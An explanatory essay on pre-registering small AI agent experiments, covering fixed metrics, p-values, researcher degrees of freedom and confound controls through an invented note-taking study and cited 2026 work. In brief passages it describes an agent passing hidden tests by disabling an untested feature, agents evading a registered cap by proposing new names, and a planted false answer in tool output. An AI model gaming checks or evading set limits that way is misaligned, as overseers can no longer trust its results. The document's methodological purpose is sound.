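# Pre-registration in small-sample AI agent experiments, and whether a changed analysis leaves the design intact

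## Agent experiments and what a pre-registration fixes

Pre-registration means putting a study's hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a dated public record before the data they cover exist. Medical researchers adopted it first, then psychologists, and in 2026 a growing number of people who run experiments on AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts over several steps, usually with tools, inside software that feeds it information. Experiments on agents are often small, sometimes with only a handful of attempts per condition, and their plans tend to need changing once work starts, for example because a provider withdraws a model, a time limit turns out to be too short, or the scoring script has a bug. Whether the result can still be interpreted as planned depends on what changed and what the researchers knew when they changed it.

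### An invented study with ten runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether telling an agent to take notes makes it more likely to succeed at a task, repairing one fault in a program of several thousand lines. The researcher writes two versions of the agent's instructions. One has a paragraph telling the agent to keep a notes file, add to it every few steps and reread it before each edit. The other replaces that paragraph with one of equal length giving neutral advice on code formatting. These two versions are the study's conditions. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task under one condition. The agent gets five runs in each condition, and starts each run with no memory of the others.

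The harness is the software around the model. It controls what the model sees, which tools it has and when an episode ends. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a harness, because the model alone has no memory between calls and cannot act. In the note-taking study, the harness supplies a file reader, an editor and a command line, and it ends the run when the agent submits a repair or reaches 200 steps. These settings matter a good deal. In experiments on four scientific tasks, Wiedmann and colleagues found that the information users gave the agent affected its scores more than the time limit or the size of the model did.

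The primary metric is the one outcome measure, named in advance, that the researcher uses to judge whether the main hypothesis is supported. Here it is success, meaning that the repaired program passes all of a set of tests hidden from the agent. The researcher will also record the number of steps and the length of the notes, but will not use either to judge the main hypothesis.

A confound is a rival explanation of a difference between the conditions. Extra text in the prompt might change the agent's behavior regardless of its content, which is why the second version includes the paragraph on formatting. The date of a run might also be a confound. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) planted a false answer in a tool's output and counted how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 repeated it. The model did so in 14 of 24 trials on August 9 and 7 of 24 on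 August 13, in what was meant to be the same condition. The drop may be due to chance or to an unannounced change at the provider, but Bronder could not tell which. A researcher who did all the note-taking runs first and the others four days later would have the same problem, so the invented study alternates between the two conditions.

Now suppose the agent succeeds in four of the five runs with notes and one of the five without. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment made no difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small yes-or-no counts, calculates it by taking the total of five successes as given and finding the probability that at least four of them would fall in the notes condition by chance. There are 252 ways to place five successes among ten runs, and 26 of them put four or five in the notes condition, so the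 p-value is 26/252, or about 0.10. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only five successes against none, five against one, or four against none would give a p-value below it.

A false positive is a test that reports an effect where there is none. If notes do nothing and the agent succeeds half the time either way, those three outcomes turn up in about 1 percent of such studies. (The threshold permits up to 5 percent, but ten yes-or-no results can produce only a few distinct p-values, and none lands just below 0.05.)

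Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if it exists, and the small study's power is low. Even if notes raised the agent's true success rate from 20 to 80 percent, the test would detect this only about 38 percent of the time. It would detect a rise from 40 to 60 percent, which most engineers would welcome, in about 5 percent of studies. For comparison, Bronder calculated that 60 trials per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 29 percent, and those trials were single replies, which cost far less than long runs.

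### Why samples are small, and what they are samples of

Agents' results vary so much between runs that one attempt is weak evidence of how well they perform. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Wiedmann and colleagues attribute about 54 percent of the variance in their scores, among genuine attempts, to differences between repeats of an identical set-up. Most researchers nevertheless run the agent once per task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which reports ten repeats of six agent configurations on a benchmark of software faults. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the repeat, a difference at least as large as many published improvements.

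Cost is one reason for so few repeats of long runs, but it is a weak excuse for not repeating short ones. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that running every combination in its design three times would take 96 runs, each covering a whole benchmark, and would cost about $7,500. The researchers instead repeated selected combinations and left 15 of the 24 treatment combinations with a single run. Shorter runs are much cheaper. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, Cochran (2026) had an agent answer questions from a 709-page collection of notes. The average cost per answer was between $0.47 and $1.11, depending on the condition, and all 960 runs cost roughly $720.

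Tasks and models are scarce too. Someone has to build each task and find a way to check the answer. Schmalbach (2026) wrote ten tasks for a pilot study of coding agents and got 64 runs from them. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) registered the hypothesis that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between the medical information they give doctors and the information they give patients. Gringras reports that the test was underpowered. It had one data point for each of the five usable models, so collecting more replies from those models would not have fixed the problem.

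The unit of analysis is what a study counts as one independent observation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns against pseudoreplication, which means counting observations as independent when they are not: "You have one experimental unit, observed a million times." If the note-taking researcher ran the agent 500 times in each condition, the two success rates would be known to within four or five percentage points, but only for this model on this fault. The fault might require the agent to remember a long list of file names. The thousand runs can't show whether notes help with any other fault, because they all test the same one.

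The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. *AI as an Agent*, an entry in a registry of social science experiments, plans 20 to 60 replies per treatment and counts each as an independent draw, reasoning that earlier prompts do not alter the model. That is reasonable for a claim about one model under one prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that such replies may be independent draws from a single model's output, but not that they resemble answers from different people, since they share the same parameters and training history. When a researcher averages 20 runs per model to compare models, the unit becomes the model, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out.

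The adjustment can greatly reduce a study's sample size. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, and its lead on one of those tasks was 0.300. If the family score is a plain average, that task accounts for 0.060, more than the whole family's lead. The author then ran the family three times per configuration and merged the repeats, so fifteen runs on each side became five paired comparisons. Cochran's 960 runs cover 40 questions, and the 4,320 episodes in the main experiment of *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) cover 30 tasks.

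For the note-taking study the unit is the run, and the conclusion has to stay with one model and one task.

### What the plan contains

A pre-registration normally sets out hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan. Researchers upload it to a time-stamped repository before they collect or inspect data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, notes that researchers may keep it hidden until they choose to release it. *Context Has a Price* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that before each experiment its dated log fixed the task set, conditions, number of runs, primary hypotheses, statistical test, correction for testing several hypotheses at once, and decision rule.

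Pre-registering an agent experiment requires some additional details. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) provides a template for researchers to record the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the limits on tokens and time, and how they will handle refusals and failed calls. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A researcher who tested fifteen prompts and registered the fifteenth has done nothing improper, but may have picked it because it gave the expected pattern, so readers should know how many were tried.

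For the note-taking study the plan might look like this:

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The notes paragraph raises the success rate |
| Conditions | Both sets of instructions, word for word |
| Task and model | One program fault; one dated model version |
| Harness | Same tools and 200-step limit in both conditions |
| Runs | Five per condition, in alternating order |
| Re-runs | Only if the harness crashes before the model's first action |
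| Primary metric | All hidden tests pass at the end of the run |
| Test and decision rule | One-sided Fisher's exact test; supported if p is at most 0.05 |
| Unfinished runs | Reaching the step limit counts as failure |
| Earlier trials | Three pilot runs, which stay out of the analysis |
| Write-up | Main result first, whatever it is, with all ten outcomes |

The number of runs is one example of why these choices need to be fixed in advance. Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five runs with notes and one of five without, which gives a p-value of 0.10. If the researcher adds one run to each condition, and the agent succeeds with notes and fails without, the counts become five of six and one of six, and p drops to 0.04. A researcher who would have stopped at ten runs after a good result, but continues after a disappointing one, gets a second chance that the p-value doesn't account for.

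Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and coauthors, who doubt that pre-registration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to try configurations until one works and then report only that one. A registered plan limits this kind of searching, as cost used to. Long agent runs are too expensive for much of it, but almost anyone can afford two extra runs.

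The items in the plan fall into three layers.

The design is everything that determines which data an experiment produces: the conditions, tasks, prompts, models, budgets, number of runs, and rules for stopping and re-running. If the researcher had chosen a 100-step limit, the agent would have produced a different set of ten runs.

The analysis is the procedure that turns the data into an estimate and a conclusion, such as Fisher's test with its threshold and the rule for unfinished runs. Anyone with the ten records could apply a different procedure without rerunning the agent.

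Reporting covers what the write-up states, in what order, and how prominently. Moving the main result from the abstract to an appendix does not change the runs or the verdict, though it may well change what readers remember.

Real changes can be harder to sort into these layers than the definitions suggest. A rule can also be fixed in advance and still be lenient. *LLM Preamble*, a 2026 project on whether a coding agent's standing instructions affect the quality of its code, fixed its scoring formula, nine sets of instructions and ten models before the main run. According to its page *Pre-registration* (2026), the hypothesis counts as supported if p falls below 0.05 in any one of three groups: all models together, the reasoning models, or the rest. Having three chances to pass raises the false-positive rate from 5 percent to roughly 10 to 14 percent, but readers can at least see this in the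 plan and give a positive result less weight.

### Where the practice came from

Clinical trials adopted pre-registration first. Researchers and drug companies tended to leave unfavorable trials unpublished, and a public list of trials under way lets readers see which ones are missing from the literature. The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From July 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors refused to consider unregistered trials for publication, which gave investigators a strong reason to register.

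Psychology adopted pre-registration later, after its replication failures. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, published replications of earlier psychology studies. According to Vaccaro's summary, 97 percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36 percent of the replications, and the replicated effects were about half as large. Critics blamed much of this on flexible choices about when to stop collecting data, what to exclude and which outcome to report. The Open Science Framework (OSF), the repository many psychologists use, now holds more than 100,000 public registrations. Pre-registration requires no approval, whereas in a Registered Report, before the data exist, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the study.

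At least seven pre-registered agent studies appeared in October and November 2026. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 465 code changes written by agents. It was registered after three pilots, the second of which had changed the research question. The design of *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) was frozen on October 28 and sent to OSF on November 3, when most of the main runs had finished but nobody had opened their output. The next day, the team withdrew a planned check on different hardware, and it made no claim about other hardware. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) studies how agents use a limited number of noisy measurements. Its researchers registered a cap on repeat orders but dropped it before the main run because agents in trials had got around it by proposing new names.

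## Why the primary metric is fixed before the results are seen

The researcher in the note-taking study could reasonably have defined success as passing every hidden test, or used the share of hidden tests passed, the number of steps the agent took, or an experienced programmer's opinion of the repair. A researcher who picks one of these measures in advance knows how often the statistical test will show an effect that isn't there, but loses that knowledge by picking after seeing the ten results.

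### The argument

An error rate describes a procedure, not a single set of ten results. A 5 percent false-positive rate means that if notes made no difference and many researchers followed the same steps on fresh runs, at most 5 percent of them would report an effect.

When a researcher looks at the results, chooses a metric and then tests it, chance has more ways to produce a significant result than if the metric had been fixed beforehand. Suppose the researcher notices that the agent took fewer steps with notes in ten runs, and decides that the number of steps is a better measure than the test score. In another ten runs, the step counts might have been equal and the test scores different, and the same researcher would have kept the test scores.

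The 5 percent false-positive rate assumes that the researcher chose the primary metric before seeing the results. The true rate is higher if the researcher saw the results first and leaned toward metrics that showed an effect.

The size of the increase is easy to calculate in the simplest case. If there is no effect, a test with false-positive rate a correctly finds nothing with probability 1 − a. If a researcher tests k independent metrics and reports whichever comes out significant, the chance of at least one false positive is

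1 − (1 − a)^k

If there is no real effect and each metric is tested at a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 14 percent with three metrics (the upper figure for the three groups in the *LLM Preamble* project), 23 percent with five and 51 percent with fourteen. These figures assume the metrics are independent. Metrics from the same runs usually overlap, so the real chance tends to be lower, and it can never exceed the threshold multiplied by the number of metrics.

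Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that multiple comparisons can be a problem even for researchers who run only one test, as many would say they do. They write a test on data y as T(y; φ), where φ stands for all the choices about what to measure, exclude and compare. In a pre-registered study, the researcher sets φ before y exists. A researcher who goes fishing computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), where they choose φ based on the data and would have chosen differently if the data had been different.

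In one of their examples, a team studying men's arm size and support for economic redistribution used the scale from its Danish study as the metric for American students, and the effect was not significant. The team then dropped two items that fitted poorly with the rest, and the effect became significant. Dropping unreliable items is sensible, but the team would have had much less reason to look for them if the full scale had given a significant result.

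A p-value depends on results that did not occur, so anyone who relies on one has to consider how they would have analyzed those results too. It may still seem unfair to criticize researchers for what they would have done with data they never saw, and Gelman and Loken accept that this is a little paradoxical.

Researchers can also insist that they would have done the same analysis whatever the data. Gelman and Loken find this hard to believe, partly because similar studies make different choices. Two 2013 studies in the same psychology journal compared women at different points in the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both found significant results, and neither team had registered its choice of days.

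This matters less when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. How one odd run is treated would hardly change the p-value with 500 runs per condition, but with five runs it can change the experiment's conclusion.

### What one run can do

Four of five runs succeeded with notes and one of five without, which gave a p-value of 0.10 on the plan's one-sided test. The more common two-sided test also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to 52/252, or 0.206.

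Now suppose the researcher reads the one run without notes that succeeded and finds that the agent made the tests pass by switching off a feature they didn't cover. Most engineers wouldn't call that a repair. If the researcher re-scores the run as a failure, the result is four of five with notes against none of five without, and the two-sided p-value becomes 10/210, or 0.048, which is statistically significant.

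The researcher could also get a p-value of 0.048 by counting an unsubmitted repair as a success. In the one failed run with notes, the agent might have written a correct repair but reached 200 steps before submitting it. Counting that run as a success would make the result five of five with notes against one of five without.

Either decision is defensible by itself, but a researcher who hopes for an effect has a reason to scrutinize only two of the ten runs. The same scrutiny of the four successes with notes might have shown that one of them also involved a switched-off feature.

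Re-scoring even one run after seeing the results can make false positives much more common. If the agent succeeds half the time in both conditions, all 1,024 possible patterns of passes and failures across ten runs are equally likely. A two-sided test gives a p-value below 0.05 in 22 of them, a false positive rate of 2.1 percent. If the researcher always found a reason to re-score one run when that would produce a significant result, the number of significant patterns would rise to 112, or 10.9 percent. Nobody finds a reason every time, so 10.9 percent is the upper limit for re-scoring one run.

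Choosing among metrics after seeing the results similarly raises the error rate. If a researcher has five independent pass-or-fail metrics, each with an error rate of 2.1 percent, and reports the best, the rate becomes 1 − (1 − 0.0215)^5, or 10.3 percent. Because the test is conservative, choosing between two metrics would keep the rate under 5 percent, at 4.2 percent, but choosing among three would raise it to 6.3 percent. Metrics on a finer scale can start closer to 5 percent. A standard rank test on step counts, with five runs per condition and no ties, has an error rate of 3.2 percent for a single metric.

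Researchers who want several metrics can correct for testing all of them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends that the registered plan name the whole family of tests that the correction covers. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With five metrics the threshold becomes 0.01, and in the note-taking study only five successes against none (p = 0.008) would pass. The stricter threshold greatly reduces power in a study that already has little, which is a good reason to have one primary metric.

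### Fixing how the metric is scored

Naming the metric in advance does little to prevent false positives if researchers can still score it in several ways. Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020), in *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, simulated experiments that measured reaction time. Researchers in that field have several accepted methods for handling outliers and skewed data, which they usually consider data cleaning rather than analysis. Combining several of these methods could easily raise the false-positive rate to 17 percent.

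The same data can also support very different conclusions, depending on the metric. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100 percent of the time, largely because so few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35 percent of the variance. A researcher who saw both figures could publish the first as a success and leave out the second.

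A useful plan therefore has to be specific. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2017), in *How To Properly Preregister A Study*, suggest imagining a skeptical reader who wonders about every choice the researcher might have made differently. "We will measure happiness" leaves that reader wondering how many measures the researcher tried, so the plan should give the exact question and its seven-point scale. They also point out that the prediction matters less than the analysis. A researcher with no idea whether notes help can still register a good test of them.

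Even specialists can leave a metric underspecified. Hofman and colleagues asked six doctoral students in machine learning to register a plan for predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Some named a standard metric but did not say whether they would report it for each category or as an average across categories.

Scoring leaves researchers even more room for choice when a language model does it. In the note-taking study, a program runs the hidden tests. Many agent tasks have no such program, so researchers ask a second model to grade the output, and the wording of that request becomes part of the metric. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that a Mistral model classifying opinions on abortion labeled 37.1 percent of them as opposed when the prompt stressed safety, and 53.9 percent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both prompts were plausible, and both results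 were well below the 67.5 percent in the reference labels.

Even the number of items per request can change the result. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged no reviews in the eight configurations that presented one at a time, but flagged 11 to 13 in each of the three that presented ten at a time. A researcher who wanted to show that AI was writing peer reviews could have produced that result by choosing the larger batch size.

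### Vaccaro's list of open choices

Researcher degrees of freedom are study choices that a researcher could defensibly make differently once the results are known. Vaccaro lists 31 for experiments with AI agents, in seven groups. The examples on the right apply them to the note-taking study.

| Vaccaro's group | A choice in the note-taking study |
|---|---|
| Agent selection | Which model version to use, and how many tokens to allow |
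| Agent scaffolding and environment | Which tools the agent gets, and what it keeps in memory |
| Prompt engineering | How to word the paragraph about notes |
| Experimental design | Which program fault to use, and how many runs to do |
| Response processing | Whether to count, repeat or drop a run in which the model refuses |
| Analysis pipeline | Whether to compare tests passed, steps or code quality |
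| Reporting | Whether to mention a second model that showed no effect |

Several of the 31 directly affect the primary metric. Researchers can define the outcome after the fact, change the rules for parsing answers, or choose a new way to average over runs. They can also calculate accuracy, win rate, a rubric score and the chance of at least one success in several attempts, then report whichever looks best.

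To show how much these choices multiply, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. The test combined nine models from three families with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. This gives 2,430 specifications, or complete sets of choices a researcher might reasonably have made.

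Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each combination. Zero means that the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. By selecting the right specifications, an author could claim that models anchor much as people do, that they do not anchor at all, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. They could even report consistent, human-like anchoring in three models from different families. This would look like a robustness check, and readers could not tell how many other combinations gave different results.

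The demonstration shows that researchers have very wide room to select a result, and that a reader who sees one specification can't tell where its result lies in the range. It doesn't give a false-positive rate, because some of the spread must come from real differences between models and questions, and the extremes of 2,430 noisy estimates would be far apart even if the true effect were the same everywhere. Most of the choices also concern the design, since researchers can change only the outlier rule without new data. Vaccaro takes no position on whether models really anchor.

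### A registered threshold that almost nothing fell below

Fafuła's *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) shows what can happen when a researcher fixes the metric in advance and it turns out badly. Abliteration is a method for making "uncensored" models. It finds the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests, and edits the weights so that the model no longer expresses it. Fafuła tested whether this also changes models' decisions that have nothing to do with refusal. Two ordinary models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and their abliterated versions made 21,600 predictions about whether Polish stocks would rise or fall.

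Fafuła registered three main hypotheses. The data supported the one about optimism, as the abliterated models predicted a rise more often than the ordinary ones, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Another hypothesis was that the ordinary models would express low confidence more often than the abliterated ones. The plan defined low confidence as a stated value of 0.45 or less.

No more than 0.2 percent of decisions met that definition in any of the four models, and the share was zero in both versions of Gemma. Qwen showed a difference of 0.15 percentage points in the predicted direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Fafuła called this difference negligible and reported the hypothesis as not confirmed, though a less careful author could have called it partial support.

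Fafuła then tried a threshold of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data. The share of low-confidence decisions in Gemma was 16 percent in the ordinary version and 30 percent in the abliterated one, the opposite of the prediction. In Qwen it was still close to zero in both versions. The paper gives both thresholds, lists the change among its deviations from the plan, and labels the second analysis exploratory.

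That seems the right way to handle it. Since the new threshold went against the hypothesis, wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the choice. But 0.60 is one of many cut-offs Fafuła could have tried, so the 14-point difference is a lead for another study to test.

The remaining hypothesis predicted that abliterated models would use fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions. The plan required Fafuła to freeze the list of words before the run, but Fafuła froze it only afterward and therefore demoted the hypothesis to exploratory. The direction of the result for Gemma depends on the list. The abliterated Gemma used 0.95 fewer words of uncertainty per 100 words than the ordinary one, as predicted. When concessive words such as "although" are also counted, it used 0.43 more words from the list per 100. Either list would have given a clear verdict on Gemma if Fafuła had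 frozen it before the run.

### Is a single registered metric too arbitrary?

Critics can accept all this and still object that a registered specification is only one of thousands that could have been chosen. Registering it does not make it representative. If Vaccaro had registered a single combination of model, prompt and question, the result would have been weak evidence about anchoring in general.

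This is true, but it is an objection to how far the result generalizes and does not affect the error rate. Even if the note-taking researcher had chosen the primary metric at random, the test would still err 2.1 percent of the time, provided the choice came before the runs.

Researchers who want a broader conclusion can register the whole set of specifications and a rule for combining the results. Vaccaro suggests several such rules, including pooling the estimates in one statistical model or judging the hypothesis by its worst result. Another is the specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced in *Specification curve analysis* (2020). The researcher lists every specification that is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, graphs all the results to see which choices make a difference, and then runs a joint test of whether the results as a whole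 could have arisen by chance. When Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three published findings, one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

The joint test compares the real curve with curves from data that contain no effect. In one version, described in the documentation for specr, a software package on R-universe, the program resamples the data many times as if the true effect were zero and plots the middle and outer limits of the resulting curves. If the real curve lies well outside those limits, chance is a poor explanation for it.

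In a study of ten runs, five with notes and five without, the researcher could test several metrics together with an exact permutation test. The plan would list, for example, five metrics and one summary of them, such as the average advantage for notes after putting all five on a common scale. The researcher would calculate that summary for each of the 252 ways to divide the runs into two groups of five, and count how many results are at least as extreme as the actual one. Each run keeps its own five values in every division, so the test needs no separate correction for overlap between the metrics. The stated error rate holds because the plan also fixes how the metrics are combined.

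Specifications that the author picks afterward offer no such protection. Thomas and colleagues argue that the choice of robustness checks is itself a degree of freedom, and that agreement among hand-picked checks does not limit how large the error can be. Vaccaro similarly compares a study that commits to three models and reports all three with one that tests six and reports the three that worked, though the two papers could look identical in print.

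Registering a set of specifications still lets a researcher choose ones that are likely to agree. Extra scoring rules add little work because they reuse the same runs, but each additional model or prompt needs new runs. A small agent study probably can't practically register more than several scoring rules for one design.

### What if the frozen metric is a bad one?

The harder objection is that researchers sometimes learn from their data that they registered the wrong plan. Vaccaro concedes that strict adherence can force researchers to report analyses they no longer think are the best. This happened on a small scale to one of the six students in the exercise by Hofman and colleagues. The student had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean, later decided the most common value would be better, and used the mean anyway.

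Sometimes a bad metric is only uninformative, like Fafuła's 0.45 threshold. The study loses one of its tests but doesn't mislead anyone. A plan can reduce this risk by including a fallback. Vaccaro's template allows such rules, for instance using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90 percent. Fafuła could have registered that if fewer than 5 percent of all decisions fell below 0.45, the analysis would instead use the least confident tenth of decisions, pooled across all four models.

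A registered threshold can also be too easy to pass. In a second task, Thomas and colleagues asked models which of two days' food logs contained fewer calories, using 100 pairs in which neither day was lower on average. Their registered rule was to count a false effect whenever a model chose the later day at least 53 percent of the time. Random choice would reach that threshold in about 31 percent of samples of 100, and they note that a conventional test would require 59 percent. Some of the 44 false effects they counted on this task are therefore probably noise. They keep the registered threshold for the main result and also report results at a range of others.

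Fixing the metric before seeing the results protects the error rate, but it doesn't make the metric valid. If agents in the note-taking study had learned to pass the hidden tests by switching off features, a significant result would still be a sound finding about passing tests, but it would be poor evidence about repairing programs. In that case, the researcher should report the registered result, explain why it doesn't answer the original question, and then report the result from a better metric, labeled as exploratory.

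Drug regulators treat such results in much the same way. According to *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), published by the US Food and Drug Administration, confidence in a trial depends partly on how far its investigators planned the primary analysis in advance. Trials in which the data influenced the choice of hypothesis can't provide formal proof that a drug works, though they can add to the evidence.

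The better metric can then become the primary metric of a new study. Gelman and Loken recommend exploring freely, then registering the finding and testing it again, wherever new data are easy to get. They describe a team that did this after finding a large and significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment. Before publishing, the team registered the same analysis and ran it on a large new sample. By its own estimate, the team had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting the effect, but the second p-value was 0.59.

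## Why confound controls are fixed before the results are seen

With a fixed metric, researchers know how often chance alone would produce a finding, but not what caused a difference. The plan also needs confound controls, features of the experiment that each rule out one rival explanation for the difference, as the formatting paragraph does in the note-taking study.

### Noise shrinks with more runs, and confounds don't

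Suppose notes have no effect, but the researcher does all the runs with notes at a quiet hour, when fewer commands time out and the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time instead of 50. With five runs per condition, the planned test would lead the researcher to wrongly credit the notes in about 2 percent of studies, because a 10-point difference is hard to detect amid that much noise. With 500 runs per condition, this rises to more than 90 percent. The extra runs reduce the noise but not the difference caused by the timing, so the researcher becomes more confident in the wrong explanation.

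Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out which errors more data can remove when a benchmark ranks models. They score the reliability of a ranking from zero to one:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, H is the variance from some models doing better with particular harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. As t grows, the terms with T and R go to zero, but H/h stays the same. If H is as large as M and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 0.67. In the data Hardy and colleagues analyzed, adding any number of tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

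A harness that helps every model equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves the models' order unchanged. A setting shared by both conditions of an experiment can also be left out, but only if it affects them equally. The 200-step limit in the note-taking study might not affect both conditions equally, since an agent that keeps notes spends some of its steps writing them.

### Controls chosen after the result

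Suppose the researcher compared the notes paragraph with no extra paragraph, and a reader objects that any extra text might have helped. The researcher could add controls with a paragraph on code formatting, advice to plan ahead, or plain filler. If the effect vanishes only against the planning advice, the researcher can leave that control out, or report it and argue that planning is a kind of note-taking, so the result supports the idea after all. With both options open, none of the controls could have counted against the claim.

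A control with few runs is also easy to pass. The researcher might compare the formatting paragraph with no paragraph and report no significant difference. With five runs on each side, the planned test usually misses even a rise from 20 to 80 percent. If the researcher tried three such checks, each on fresh runs, at least one would miss an effect that large about 95 percent of the time.

Surveys of other fields suggest that researchers favor controls that find no problem. In economics, a placebo test applies the main analysis where there should be no effect, for example to the years before a law changed. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, collected such tests from 377 papers. If there was no real effect in any of the tests, 2.5 percent should have been significant in the same direction as the main result, but on average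 only 1.29 percent were. In at least 98.9 percent of the papers, the economists concluded that the placebo tests supported their design, and some counted even a significant effect in the opposite direction as support.

Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, found the same pattern in experiments on animal behavior. They looked at 250 articles in which researchers randomly assigned animals to groups and then checked whether the groups differed in a trait such as body size. About 5 percent of the articles should have reported a significant difference by chance, but only 1.6 percent did. Chuard and colleagues think the researchers mostly left out tests that found a difference, though they can't rule out that some adjusted the data until the difference went away.

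Neither survey covers agent experiments, but anyone who runs a control hoping to find nothing has the same incentive. A plan therefore needs to fix the control and how each possible outcome will be interpreted.

### Common confounds in agent experiments

| Possible confound | Control to write into the plan |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | Give the comparison condition equally long text without the instruction under test |
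| Token budget | Set one limit for both conditions and count every model call |
| Harness settings | Use the same tools, memory, time limits and retry rules |
| Provider routing | Fix the provider and the reasoning setting, and log both |
| Model version | Use one dated version for every condition |
| Date and order of runs | Mix the conditions at random within each session |
| Simulated user | Keep its model, prompt and language the same, and don't also test that model |
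| Model used as judge | Hide the condition from it, mix the order, and check it against human labels |

Changing one feature of a text can also change its length. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Junjie Chen translated the documents a customer-service agent reads from English into Chinese, and the agents stalled less often. The Chinese policy document had 36 percent as many characters as the English one, so shorter text might have explained the improvement. Chen therefore also tested the Chinese text padded to the English length. The share of stalled runs changed by about half a percentage point, so length is unlikely to explain the overall effect of the translation. Chen didn't make a padded version of each document, so the control is weaker evidence about the role of length in the separate tests of each one.

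A token budget is fair only if it covers all the tokens a harness uses. Some harnesses make extra model calls to summarize earlier steps, and *MedicalHarness* (2026) counts those calls toward the limit. It also holds the tasks, model checkpoint, serving software, context window, deadline and random seeds fixed when it swaps harnesses.

The harness can affect results more than the treatment does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The model solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in a standardized harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

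Even the computer's memory can affect an agent's results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports running one model in one harness on the same tasks under six limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest. Some of the extra resources only prevented crashes, but those beyond about three times the recommended amount let the agent solve problems it otherwise couldn't. On one task, some models began by installing large software packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and didn't run out. A tight limit would therefore favor the second approach even if it were the same for all models.

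A model provider can make changes without telling anyone. According to *Amendments to the pre-registration*, a page of the *LLM Preamble* project, one call to a model identifier returned 6,258 reasoning tokens and another call to the same identifier returned none. Bronder's two batches, run four days apart, may have differed for a similar reason. Anthropic's engineers have noticed, but not measured, success rates changing with the time of day, and they recommend running tests at several times and on several days.

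Spreading runs over several days helps only if each day includes every condition. Chen found that agents stalled 1.1 percentage points less often when only the tool descriptions were in Chinese than when all the documents were. The confidence interval excluded zero, but the two sets of runs were at least a day apart and the provider offered no fixed model version, so Chen declined to conclude that translating less works better.

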